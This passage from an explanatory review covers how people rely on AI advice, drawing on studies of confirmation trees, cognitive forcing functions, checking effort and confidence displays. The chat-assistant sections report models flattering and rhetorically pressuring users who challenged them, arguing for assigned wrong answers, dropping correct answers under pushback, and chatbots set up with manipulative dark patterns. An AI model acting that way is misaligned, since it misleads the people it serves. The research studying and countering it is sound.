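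The pooled rates suggest that accepting too little advice was the bigger problem. For people who saw the advice, H was 0.34 and F was 0.20, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of 0.63. If siding with the AI counts as accepting its advice, H for the second person in the tree was 0.71 and F was 0.53, which gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a criterion of −0.31. These figures are rough because they come from averages, but they show very little difference in discrimination, while the second person sided with the AI much more often, without knowing its answer.

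It helped to side with the AI more often because the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. The second person also settled about 62% of them correctly, so always following the AI would have been about as accurate as using the tree. The argument for the tree is that it requires an independent human judgment in support of every decision, which matters where the law or professional practice requires a person to answer for the outcome.

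The simple formula wrongly assumes that the second person is equally accurate whether or not the machine has erred. The observed success rates were 71% when the machine was right and 47% when it was wrong. Cases that misled the machine tended to mislead people as well.

As a result, when the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people who saw the advice and 17.2 points less accurate than unaided people. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people who saw the advice and 15.9 points more accurate than unaided people. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. That would reverse if an error did about three times as much harm when the AI was wrong as when it was right. A hospital that mainly wants protection against a rare but serious machine failure could therefore be worse off with the tree than with ordinary advice.

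### The second person in practice

The "second person" in these datasets had judged the case in the ordinary way, with no reason to think anyone disputed it, and was not serving as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would see only disputed cases and would know it. If they also learned which answer came from the machine, they would be receiving advice, and their judgment would no longer be independent. The first person might also take less care, knowing someone else would handle the difficult cases.

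Software can reduce the first two problems by hiding both earlier answers from the tiebreaker and mixing in some cases on which the first person and the machine agreed. The tiebreaker would then not know which cases were in dispute, and the added cases would reveal some errors that the first person and the machine share. But each added case takes up the tiebreaker's time.

The figures for people who saw advice also have limits. In four of the ten datasets, one group worked with the AI and another without it, so the researchers had to use differences between the groups to infer how often people accepted contrary advice. In several others, people answered before they saw the advice, which can make them less willing to accept it. The reported 34% is therefore not a rate that designers should expect from every interface.

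The tree also used more human labour in this comparison, since it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while ordinary advice needed only one. A fairer test would let people receiving advice ask for a second opinion equally often.

*Beyond AI advice* answers the objection about cost in two ways. First, the savings from fewer errors can pay for the extra labour. In breast screening, for instance, occasionally adding a second radiologist might cost less than the cancers found late and needless follow-up tests that this would prevent. The researchers pose this as a question and don't calculate the costs.

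Their second answer is to reserve the most skilled people for disagreements, so that a senior doctor reviews only the cases on which a junior doctor and the AI differ. They tested this in the datasets where the same people had judged with and without AI, dividing those people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree was 17 points more accurate than AI advice for people in the bottom third and 5.6 points more accurate for people in the top third. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, it was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate than advice for every group. A hospital that assigned whoever was free as tiebreaker could lose the entire benefit.

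Whether the tree requires more readings also depends on the clinic's current practice. Berger and colleagues note that European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently. A clinic that follows the guidelines would need fewer readings if it switched to the tree, but a clinic with one radiologist per mammogram would need more.

### Acting only when both agree

When doing nothing is a safe default, the institution can act only if both judgments favour it, so nobody has to break the tie. Berger and colleagues trace the idea to the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who in the 1980s compared hierarchies, where everyone must approve a proposal, with polyarchies, where one approval is enough. Hierarchies produce fewer false alarms than polyarchies but miss more cases that warrant action.

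Suppose a person raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases and misses 20% of real ones, while a machine raises a false alarm in 5% and misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of harmless cases. But both detect only 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of real cases, so a rule that requires both to raise an alarm misses 28%. The table applies each rule to 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real. The second person in the tree has the same error rates as the first.

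| Rule | Real cases missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 | 990 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 495 |
| Act only if both say yes | 28 | 50 |
| Act if either says yes | 2 | 1,436 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 7 | 188 |

Requiring agreement removes about 95% of the person's false alarms, but it misses more real cases than the person or the machine would alone. This is worthwhile when a mistaken action is hard to undo and a missed case is likely to come up again, as with surgery on a slow-growing lesion. It works poorly in a screening programme because the next chance to catch a missed tumour may be two years away.

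The tree has fewer errors of both kinds than either the person or the machine, but it needs a second person for about 1,400 of the 10,000 cases. The results for all the combined rules assume independence. If the same features mislead both the person and the machine, requiring agreement will remove fewer false alarms than the table shows. If the two tend to miss the same cases, the miss rate under that rule will also be lower than 28%.

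Designers can also move the tree towards either extreme by changing how much evidence is needed for the machine's output to be yes. Acting would require a yes from both people if the output were always no, but from only one if it were always yes. Settings in between give intermediate mixtures of misses and false alarms, so an institution can choose one that reflects the harm each error does.

### Settling the disagreement by arguing with the model

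People who use a chat assistant often have no second person to consult, so they ask the model to justify an answer they doubt. This can reveal a useful fact or a flaw in the model's reasoning. But the person is then using one side of the disagreement to help settle it, and a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues of 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers examined 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies. When consultants questioned its recommendation, the model typically produced more statistics in support of it. Further challenges did not change the recommendation but brought apologies, flattery and assurances of effort,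 then a wider mixture of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

It is less clear how much harm this did. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it had none, defending a recommendation is not in itself an error. Walsh also does not report how often consultants accepted wrong conclusions. The size of the study varies between summaries too. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, while Walsh gives 72, which may be only those who tried to check the model's work.

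*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that used questions with known answers. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. In the last conversation, it always argued against the student's own answer.

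The students switched to the model's answer in 79% of these final conversations. They switched 76% of the time when the model was right and 82% when it was wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

Seeing a model's poor record only partly protected students from being persuaded by it. Some students saw the model argue for the wrong answer four times in a row and learned the correct answer after each conversation. It still persuaded 61% of them on the last question. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, as most workplaces do for at least a while. Students then had no reliable way to learn which models to trust, and a model that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always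 been right.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary assistant would produce, because the model was instructed to persuade and allowed to give false information, and the last question was one on which the student had been especially unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students had recorded an answer and a confidence rating before each conversation, but this judge-first procedure did not stop them from being talked out of right answers. In a later experiment, conversations were substantially more persuasive than the model's answer alone. A designer who wants the person's first judgment to count might therefore show the model's answer without opening a chat about it.

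Models can also abandon their answers too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often language models did this when a user objected. When the user only asked whether it was sure, one model, DeepSeek-V3, gave up 27% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Whether it kept an answer was therefore some evidence of whether the answer was right, but not enough to settle a dispute. In the earlier example, the machine was right in 63% of disagreements. If it responded to challenges as DeepSeek-V3 did, the answers it kept would be right about 76% of the time, and those it gave up would still be right about 44% of the time.

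Walsh reports that the researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic replies. They also recommend "judge agents", separate language models that criticise the first model's output. A judge agent may catch errors that the person would miss, but its criticism is still machine advice that the person has to weigh, and two similar models may make the same mistake. Checking a source outside the chat gives a person working alone some evidence that the model did not select. If a colleague is available, they should judge the case before reading the conversation, because the transcript would expose them to the same arguments that may have misled the first person.

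## Do cognitive forcing functions make people think?

People can follow a judge-first procedure without thinking much about the case. The veterinary radiologists could leave a "no" in place for findings they had never considered, and students who had recorded their own answers still gave up correct ones on a chatbot's advice. Designers add cognitive forcing functions to make people reason about the case. In the best-known experiment, people who used them were more than three times as likely to make the right first choice when the machine was wrong, but they were no more accurate overall. Later tests have had mixed results, and there is little direct evidence that forcing functions work by making people think.

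### Origins in diagnostic error

The idea of cognitive forcing functions comes from medicine. Doctors who miss a diagnosis often have the knowledge to make it, but they settle too soon on a familiar pattern or combine the evidence badly. A forcing function intervenes while the doctor is deciding. In a diagnostic time-out, for example, the doctor pauses to reconsider the diagnosis before acting on it. A checklist can prompt the doctor to rule out particular alternatives.

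These measures are based on the dual-process theory of thought. People make most decisions quickly, by recognising patterns and applying rules of thumb. They rarely use slower, analytical thinking, which takes effort. Quick thinking is usually good enough and is a large part of expertise, but it produces predictable errors. A forcing function is supposed to make the person switch to analysis when quick thinking is likely to fail.

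The medical evidence is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions on case scenarios. Training doctors to use forcing strategies on their own is less dependable, because they have to remember to use them at the right moment. Sherbino found that such training did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases. In a randomised trial by Jenkins, however, training mental health professionals to recognise and counter cognitive errors made them more accurate at diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. That trial also used written cases, so none of the three studies shows how well these methods work on a ward.

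### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. People must make the effort to study each explanation if it is to help them notice a machine's faulty reasoning, as designers had hoped. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general opinion of the machine's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that opinion.

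The researchers recruited 260 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed results from 199 after exclusions. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten options.

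A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised in the photograph and suggested four replacements, with estimates of carbohydrates saved and similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient instead.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs. The "update" design was a judge-first procedure. In the "wait" design, people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, which gave them time to form their own hypothesis. The "on demand" design hid the suggestion until people clicked a button, on the theory that they would pay more attention to advice they had requested. Some of the other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The rest worked without AI.

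The table combines the three forcing designs and the two designs that showed the explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly named | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredients, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
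| Made the best choice of both ingredients, meals the AI got wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design did significantly better than people who saw the explanation immediately, but much worse than people with no AI. The AI's errors lowered the share who removed the right ingredient by 41 percentage points, and the forcing designs reduced that drop by 19 points.

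Over all the meals, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, the averages imply that about 72% of people removed the right ingredient on those meals when they saw explanations immediately, and about 67% did with forcing. The forcing designs reduced overreliance but also seem to have caused some underreliance.

These estimates also give a rough measure of how well people distinguished right advice from wrong (d′). If removing the ingredient that the AI named counts as accepting its advice, d′ rises from about 0.22 with immediate explanations to 0.49 with forcing. The criterion moves from −0.47 to −0.20, so people were less ready to accept advice in general. The higher d′ doesn't prove that people examined the advice more closely, because someone who ignores the AI and solves the puzzle alone will also agree with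 it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

The experiment did not measure reasoning directly. Participants rated the task about as difficult with forcing (an average of 2.84 out of 5) as with immediate explanations (2.86), but they may have thought harder without finding it more difficult. They may also have relied more on their own answers without examining the AI's. In the on-demand design, for example, anyone who never clicked the button never saw the advice, so they could not follow it when it was wrong. People in the face-matching experiment likewise went without the advice on most pairs.

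The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but only about 47 people on average used each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It therefore supports forcing in general more than it supports any one of the designs, whether a delay, a button or a first answer.

Buçinca and colleagues also draw a lesson about testing explanations. Some studies ask participants to predict the AI's output from its explanation, instead of making a decision with its help. That task is a strong forcing function, because nobody can do it without reading the explanation. An interface that performs well in such a study may perform worse when people are focused on their own decision.

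### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Many later papers cite the experiment as evidence of a tradeoff between effectiveness and popularity, but the direct comparisons are weaker than this suggests. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant.

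The stronger support comes from correlations. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But this does not show that effective designs make people dislike the system, because a participant who noticed that the AI had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates had good reason to trust it less, whichever design they were using.

Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether forcing helped some people more than others. They used four questionnaire items to measure need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. The table shows what each half did on the meals that the AI got wrong.

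| On meals the AI got wrong | Need for cognition | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient the AI named | High | 77% | 57% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI named | Low | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | High | 8% | 29% |
| Removed the right ingredient | Low | 9% | 26% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredients | High | 2% | 11% |
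| Made the best choice of both ingredients | Low | 3% | 6% |

The researchers conclude that forcing benefited people with a high need for cognition more, and could widen the gap between them and people with a low need. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Both groups became much better at removing the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Only the high-need group improved significantly at choosing both ingredients, but that doesn't show that the groups differ, because the difference between them may not itself be significant.

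Surprisingly, the table also shows that when explanations appeared immediately, people who enjoyed effortful thought followed the AI's wrong choice more often than those who did not. Those who did not enjoy it avoided some of the AI's errors only by making different ones. Enjoying effortful thought evidently did not protect people from overreliance in this task.

People with a high need for cognition gained more from the forcing designs, but they trusted them less than immediate explanations (3.56 compared with 3.89) and liked them less (3.44 compared with 3.75). Forcing had no significant effect on the ratings of people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that software could therefore use stricter designs with people who are less inclined to think hard. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* takes up the idea of adapting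 support to the person, and treats need for cognition as a particularly relevant individual difference.

Buçinca and colleagues also propose using forcing functions only in the few cases where they would probably improve the decision. That would limit the annoyance, but the software would have to predict those cases. The AI in their experiment would have predicted them poorly if it had no sign that an ingredient was missing from its list.

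A later study raises doubts about using forcing functions where the stakes are higher. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three of them with 373 participants who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) reports that none of the three reduced the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, and that the failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. This supports the worry that forcing functions help least with people who don't enjoy effortful thought. The kind of decision may also matter, because people can't check a prediction of violence as directly as they can check a list of ingredients against a photograph, and pausing gives them no new information about the patient.

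### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a rival account of overreliance, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against what they stand to gain by checking. On this view, accepting a machine's answer without checking can be reasonable, and the remedy is to make checking easier.

A simplified version of the argument compares three options. Accepting the recommendation takes no effort but has an expected loss of p × L, where p is the chance that the machine is wrong and L is the person's loss from an error. Checking the recommendation takes effort c, and solving the problem alone takes effort s. If checking catches every error, it is the best option only when c is less than both p × L and s.

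Suppose a person would spend 120 seconds to avoid an error and thinks the machine is wrong in one case out of four. Checking is then worthwhile if it takes less than 30 seconds. If the person thinks the machine is wrong in only one case out of 50, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 2.4 seconds. A forced wait of 30 seconds removes the time saved by accepting the machine's advice immediately, but checking still takes as much effort as before.

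Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how the researchers tested their account with mazes. Online workers had to find the correct exit from easy, medium and hard mazes with the help of an AI. The AI named an exit and gave either no explanation or one of several kinds. The most laborious was turn-by-turn directions. The simplest was a picture that showed the AI's path in red up to the point where it hit a barrier and in blue after that, so that a mistake was visible at a glance.

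The turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, presumably because following them took about as much work as solving the maze. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise the full series of five studies, with 731 participants, as showing that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

Earlier studies of explanations had disappointing results partly because many explanations describe how the machine reached its answer, which gives the person more to read without making the answer easier to test. But the simplest maze explanation gives more help than a real system is likely to. To change the colour of the path at a barrier, the software has to detect that the path fails, and a real system that could do that would not have recommended the path. Easy checks are more realistic where the software can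 show its claim beside the evidence, as when it marks the location of a suspected aneurysm on a scan.

Research on partial explanations suggests the same. A partial explanation shows some of the AI's solution and leaves the person to work out the rest, which builds a forcing function into the explanation. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. Partial solutions demand more thought, so they should have done better if thinking were all that mattered. Complete solutions are easier to check, and that seems to have mattered more.

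The effort of checking explains the nutrition experiment less easily. When the AI failed to recognise an ingredient, people could have found this out by comparing a short list with a photograph, yet 64% of those shown immediate explanations removed the ingredient the AI named. The check was probably harder than it sounds, because people also had to know which ingredient was highest in carbohydrates, and only about half got this right without AI. They also had little to gain, since the task paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch of participants.

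Both accounts may be partly right. Forcing functions make it harder to accept an answer immediately, but they don't make the answer easier to test, as better evidence can. A designer who adds only forcing functions may find that people wait, click or type as required and then accept the recommendation anyway.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Most of this research concerns single recommendations, but newer AI tools also write long documents and propose plans for complex tasks. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on 214 people who reviewed such plans. For each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced from it. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated.

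Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. One group then selected a step and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted it as overreliance when a participant's feedback failed to identify a planted error.

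Overreliance was lowest in the group that identified assumptions and highest in the group that considered what-if questions. The difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Answering both kinds of question was no better than identifying assumptions alone. These results suggest that designers should prefer questions about assumptions to what-if questions, but they don't show that either is better than a "Proceed" button.

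A second analysis adjusted for the task and for differences between participants. It found that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback (an odds ratio of 0.45), although that group was the most accurate of the four in the unadjusted figures. The adjusted analysis also reversed the order of the tasks, so that those with planted errors appeared easier than those without. These two reversals suggest that the analysis may have counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. If so, it is evidence that questions about assumptions worked better than the control; otherwise, it contradicts the study's main conclusion.

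The two kinds of question also differed in how specific they were. GPT-4o had written questions about assumptions for each step of each plan, with possible answers to choose from, while the what-if questions followed a general template. Participants in the assumptions group may therefore have done better because they had specific claims to check against the task, as the cost-of-checking account would predict, and not because of the type of reasoning involved.

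Neither kind of question significantly increased participants' cognitive load. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, even though overreliance was highest in the group that received them. Developers who choose a forcing function by asking users which one helped could choose the wrong one.

### Machines that question the user

A more ambitious proposal is the reflection machine, which is designed mainly to question people's decisions. It prompts a person to justify or reconsider a conclusion without offering its own answer. Its questions might be about what evidence would change the person's mind, or why a particular symptom doesn't count against the diagnosis. Unlike a critiquing system, it leaves the person to find a better answer, so there is no new recommendation to accept without thinking.

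Another approach is to show people counter-evidence. Philosophers use the term "defeater" for a consideration that removes the justification for a belief, and they distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a flight instrument that shows no fire when there is a fire alert. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the source in this case. For example, a scan may come from a type of machine that was absent from the AI's training data. The AI's output may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence of what the scan shows.

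Defeaters give people something specific to consider, unlike a delay or a general request to reflect. Undercutting defeaters may also help against strong automation bias, because they challenge the machine's authority directly.

Danry and colleagues (2023) had an AI present its assessments of arguments as questions. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people judged the arguments better with these questions than when the AI explained its assessment or gave no feedback. The study shows that the form of advice matters, but because the questions depended on the AI's own analysis, it doesn't show that a machine can direct people to errors it has missed. Fischer and colleagues have developed a taxonomy of Socratic questions for machine-assisted decisions, which Ghosh and colleagues cite as an example of prompts grounded in theories of reasoning.

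The source of the questions is a serious problem for any such system. In the nutrition experiment, an AI that had not recognised an ingredient could not have asked people about it. A separate system might detect what the first one missed, unless it misses the same things. Generic questions don't depend on what an AI detects, but people have to work out how to apply them to the case, which brings back the effort of checking.

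Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a separate system of this kind. Their browser tool monitors a person's conversation with a chatbot and warns when a reply contains a "dark pattern", a manipulative technique such as flattery or unjustified promotion of a brand. Such a warning resembles an undercutting defeater because it gives the person a reason to distrust the reply. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had set up the chatbot to use these manipulative techniques.

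The researchers compared four versions of the tool with a control group that had no tool. Two versions briefed people on dark patterns beforehand, and two warned them during the conversation. One of each kind only prompted people to reflect, while the other included a forcing function that required a response. The control group followed 71.7% of the manipulated recommendations. People warned during the conversation followed 53.7% if they could simply read the warnings and 63.0% if they also had to write a response. Of these two versions, only the one without the forcing function differed significantly from the control group.

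The groups averaged only 30 people, and the two versions with live warnings did not differ significantly, so this result doesn't show that the forcing function did harm. But it provides no evidence that requiring a response added anything to the warning. The result also covers only manipulated recommendations, so the warnings may have made people more suspicious of good advice too.

People who resisted the recommendations did not necessarily recognise the manipulation. Participants could flag replies they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The live warnings without a forcing function led people to follow fewer manipulated recommendations, but flagging and reported awareness did not increase correspondingly. A safeguard can apparently change what people decide without making them better at explaining what was wrong with the advice.

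## Does showing the machine's uncertainty tell people when to doubt it?

A forcing function requires the same effort on every case, including the many that the machine gets right. Displaying the machine's uncertainty is meant to let people save their scrutiny for its least certain answers. Experiments give this idea some support, since pilots and fact-checkers both did better with confidence information that changed from case to case. General warnings have helped less consistently, and highlighting doubtful words in a language model's answer mostly made people less willing to follow it. Even a good display helps only if people who doubt the machine's answer can find a better one.

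### What a confidence score promises

A machine is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 200 answers it gives with 90% confidence, 180 should be right. If only 150 are right, the machine is overconfident, and a person who trusts the score will accept too many of its answers.

A confidence score can be calibrated without showing people which answers to doubt. A machine that gets 180 of 200 answers right could give every answer a score of 90% and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help anyone find the 20 errors. Suppose a second, equally accurate machine gives 97.5% to 160 answers, of which 156 are right, and 60% to the other 40, of which 24 are right. It is also calibrated, but 16 of its 20 errors are among the 40 answers with low scores. Someone with time to check only 40 answers could cover 80% of the second machine's errors by checking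 those with low scores, but would cover only about 20% of the first machine's by picking answers at random.

Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a machine gives 200 answers with 90% confidence. Of these, 190 concern images from a hospital's usual scanner, and 176 are right. The other ten concern images from a new scanner, and only four are right. In total, 180 of the 200 answers are right, so the machine looks well calibrated. But its answers are right about 93% of the time on familiar images and only 40% of the time on unfamiliar ones, where a doctor most needs a warning.

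One reason for such failures is that a typical classifier divides 100% of its confidence among a fixed list of answers. A model trained only on healthy lungs and pneumonia must split its confidence between those two even if the scan shows a collapsed lung, and may put nearly all of it on one. Designers can correct a model's scores by comparing them with known outcomes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) points out that designers can repeat this correction as the data slowly change. The correction does little for a sudden change or a rare kind of case, because designers need enough known outcomes to make it.

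### From scores to sets of answers

A machine can express doubt in several forms. The table shows how each might look to a doctor examining a skin lesion.

| Display | What the doctor might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Melanoma, 62%" | The number may not hold for this kind of case |
| Graded alarm | Amber for "possible", red for "probable" | Cases at the same level can differ a good deal |
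| Set of possible answers | "Melanoma or benign mole" | A large set leaves most of the work to the doctor |
| Highlighted words | A written report with doubtful words in red | The colour may mark uncertain wording instead of uncertain facts |
| Hedged language | "I'm not sure, but this may be melanoma" | Readers differ in how much doubt they take from the same words |

Conformal prediction is a method for building a set of answers that contains the right one a chosen percentage of the time. The designer runs the model on cases that it did not train on and whose right answers are known, and records the confidence it gave the right answer in each. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the designer ranks these confidences from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 15%, each later set includes every answer the model gives at least 15%. A lesion that the model rates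 as 60% melanoma, 25% benign mole, 10% wart and 5% cyst gets a set of two, melanoma and benign mole, while a clear case with 95% on one answer gets a set of one.

A prediction set with a 90% guarantee will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's own confidence scores are badly calibrated. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and it applies only to the average. If nine tenths of cases are common and the sets contain the right answer in 95% of those, they can miss it in more than half of the rest and still reach 90% overall. A small set on an unfamiliar case can therefore be as misleading as a high confidence score.

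*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed-size sets with the same coverage. Both kinds of set offer alternatives, but only conformal sets grow when the model is less sure, so the result suggests that people benefited from this variation. The trial doesn't show how people would perform on cases unlike those used to set the cutoff.

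### Pilots and icing

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make it stall, and the crew has little time to respond. A decision aid can use a status display, which shows the problem (such as ice on the tail), or a command display, which shows the pilot what to do about it.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared status displays with command displays. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle icing. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be the better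 choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Status displays probably did less harm because pilots still had to choose a response, which gave them a chance to notice that the description didn't fit. But status displays can be wrong too, and by themselves they don't show pilots how far to trust them.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the system's overall reliability. The other half also saw its current confidence, updated continually, and how that confidence had changed over time.

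Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Both groups could see how the aircraft was behaving, so the display seems to have made pilots more ready to act on what they saw. Many products provide an overall reliability figure, which is the same in every case and so can't show when a particular response needs to be checked again.

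### Better-placed trust without better decisions

People can trust a machine at the right times and still make no better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict others' incomes from census details with the help of a model. Seeing the model's confidence scores helped people trust it more when it was more reliable, but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that accuracy may also depend on whether people know things the model does not.

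Suppose the model is 60% confident in an answer, and a person looking at the same details would be right 58% of the time. The person has good reason to doubt the model but would lose two percentage points of accuracy by replacing its answer with their own. Doubt helps only if the person's judgment is better than the model's on those cases, or if it leads them to look for more evidence.

### The fact-checking study

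In the first stage of their study, Agarwal and colleagues, economists at MIT and Purdue University, had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each one, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated against known answers.

The conditions were unusually favourable. Participants learned what calibration meant and practised on five statements. They could search the web, which the model could not do. They earned more for accurate answers and saw the correct answer after each statement. Few workplaces provide such prompt and complete feedback.

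People were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had always followed the model (73.3%). When the model put the probability at 50%, which favors neither answer, people did better than the model and were right 62% of the time. But when it put the probability below about 33% or above about 69%, they did worse than if they had accepted its answer.

People also put in less effort when the model was confident, spending roughly 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it means the model's confident errors get the least scrutiny. People still overruled confident estimates too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment, since 29% of the statements participants rated as definitely false were true. Their analysis suggests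 that people gave about the right weight to the model's estimates but too much to their own information. The analysis relies on assumptions about how people combine the two, but if it is right, a better display of the machine's confidence would address only part of the problem.

In the second stage, new participants tried five arrangements. In two of them, the model judged the statements on which it had high confidence, and people judged only the rest.

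| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without individual estimates | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| Model decides confident cases; people see the exact estimate on the rest | 74.9% |
| Model decides confident cases; people see no individual estimates on the rest | 74.7% |

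Seeing the model's estimates improved accuracy by about 3.5 points when people judged every statement. When the model decided the cases where it was confident and people judged the rest, seeing the estimates added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. People apparently benefited from the estimates mainly by learning when to believe the machine. Those who judged the uncertain cases without individual estimates still knew that about 57% of those statements were true.

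Three levels worked as well as exact numbers, which is encouraging for graded alarms. But participants saw the levels as probabilities of 24%, 57% and 81%, so the result doesn't show whether people would respond the same way to colours or to words such as "likely".

The two most accurate arrangements also removed human judgment from the confident cases. That may be reasonable for checking statements about Wikipedia facts, where the model's confidence was calibrated on the same kind of material. It is much riskier where the model can assign high confidence to unfamiliar cases, because nobody would review them.

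### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing answers

Language models pose a further problem because a single reply can contain many claims. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways to make people more careful with such replies. The 400 online participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. For each question, they answered alone, read advice generated by GPT-4o and answered again. The experiment therefore tested what the three measures could add to a judge-first procedure.

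One group saw the advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it and adapt it to their problem. A second saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third received an "implicit answer", which gave either the arguments for an answer without stating it or the steps of a calculation without the result. A control group saw the advice with no changes.

The software highlighted a word, or part of a word, in strong red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A low probability can mean that the model was unsure of a fact, or that several words would have worked equally well. Participants did not know how the software chose which words to highlight, so they had little basis for telling which was the case.

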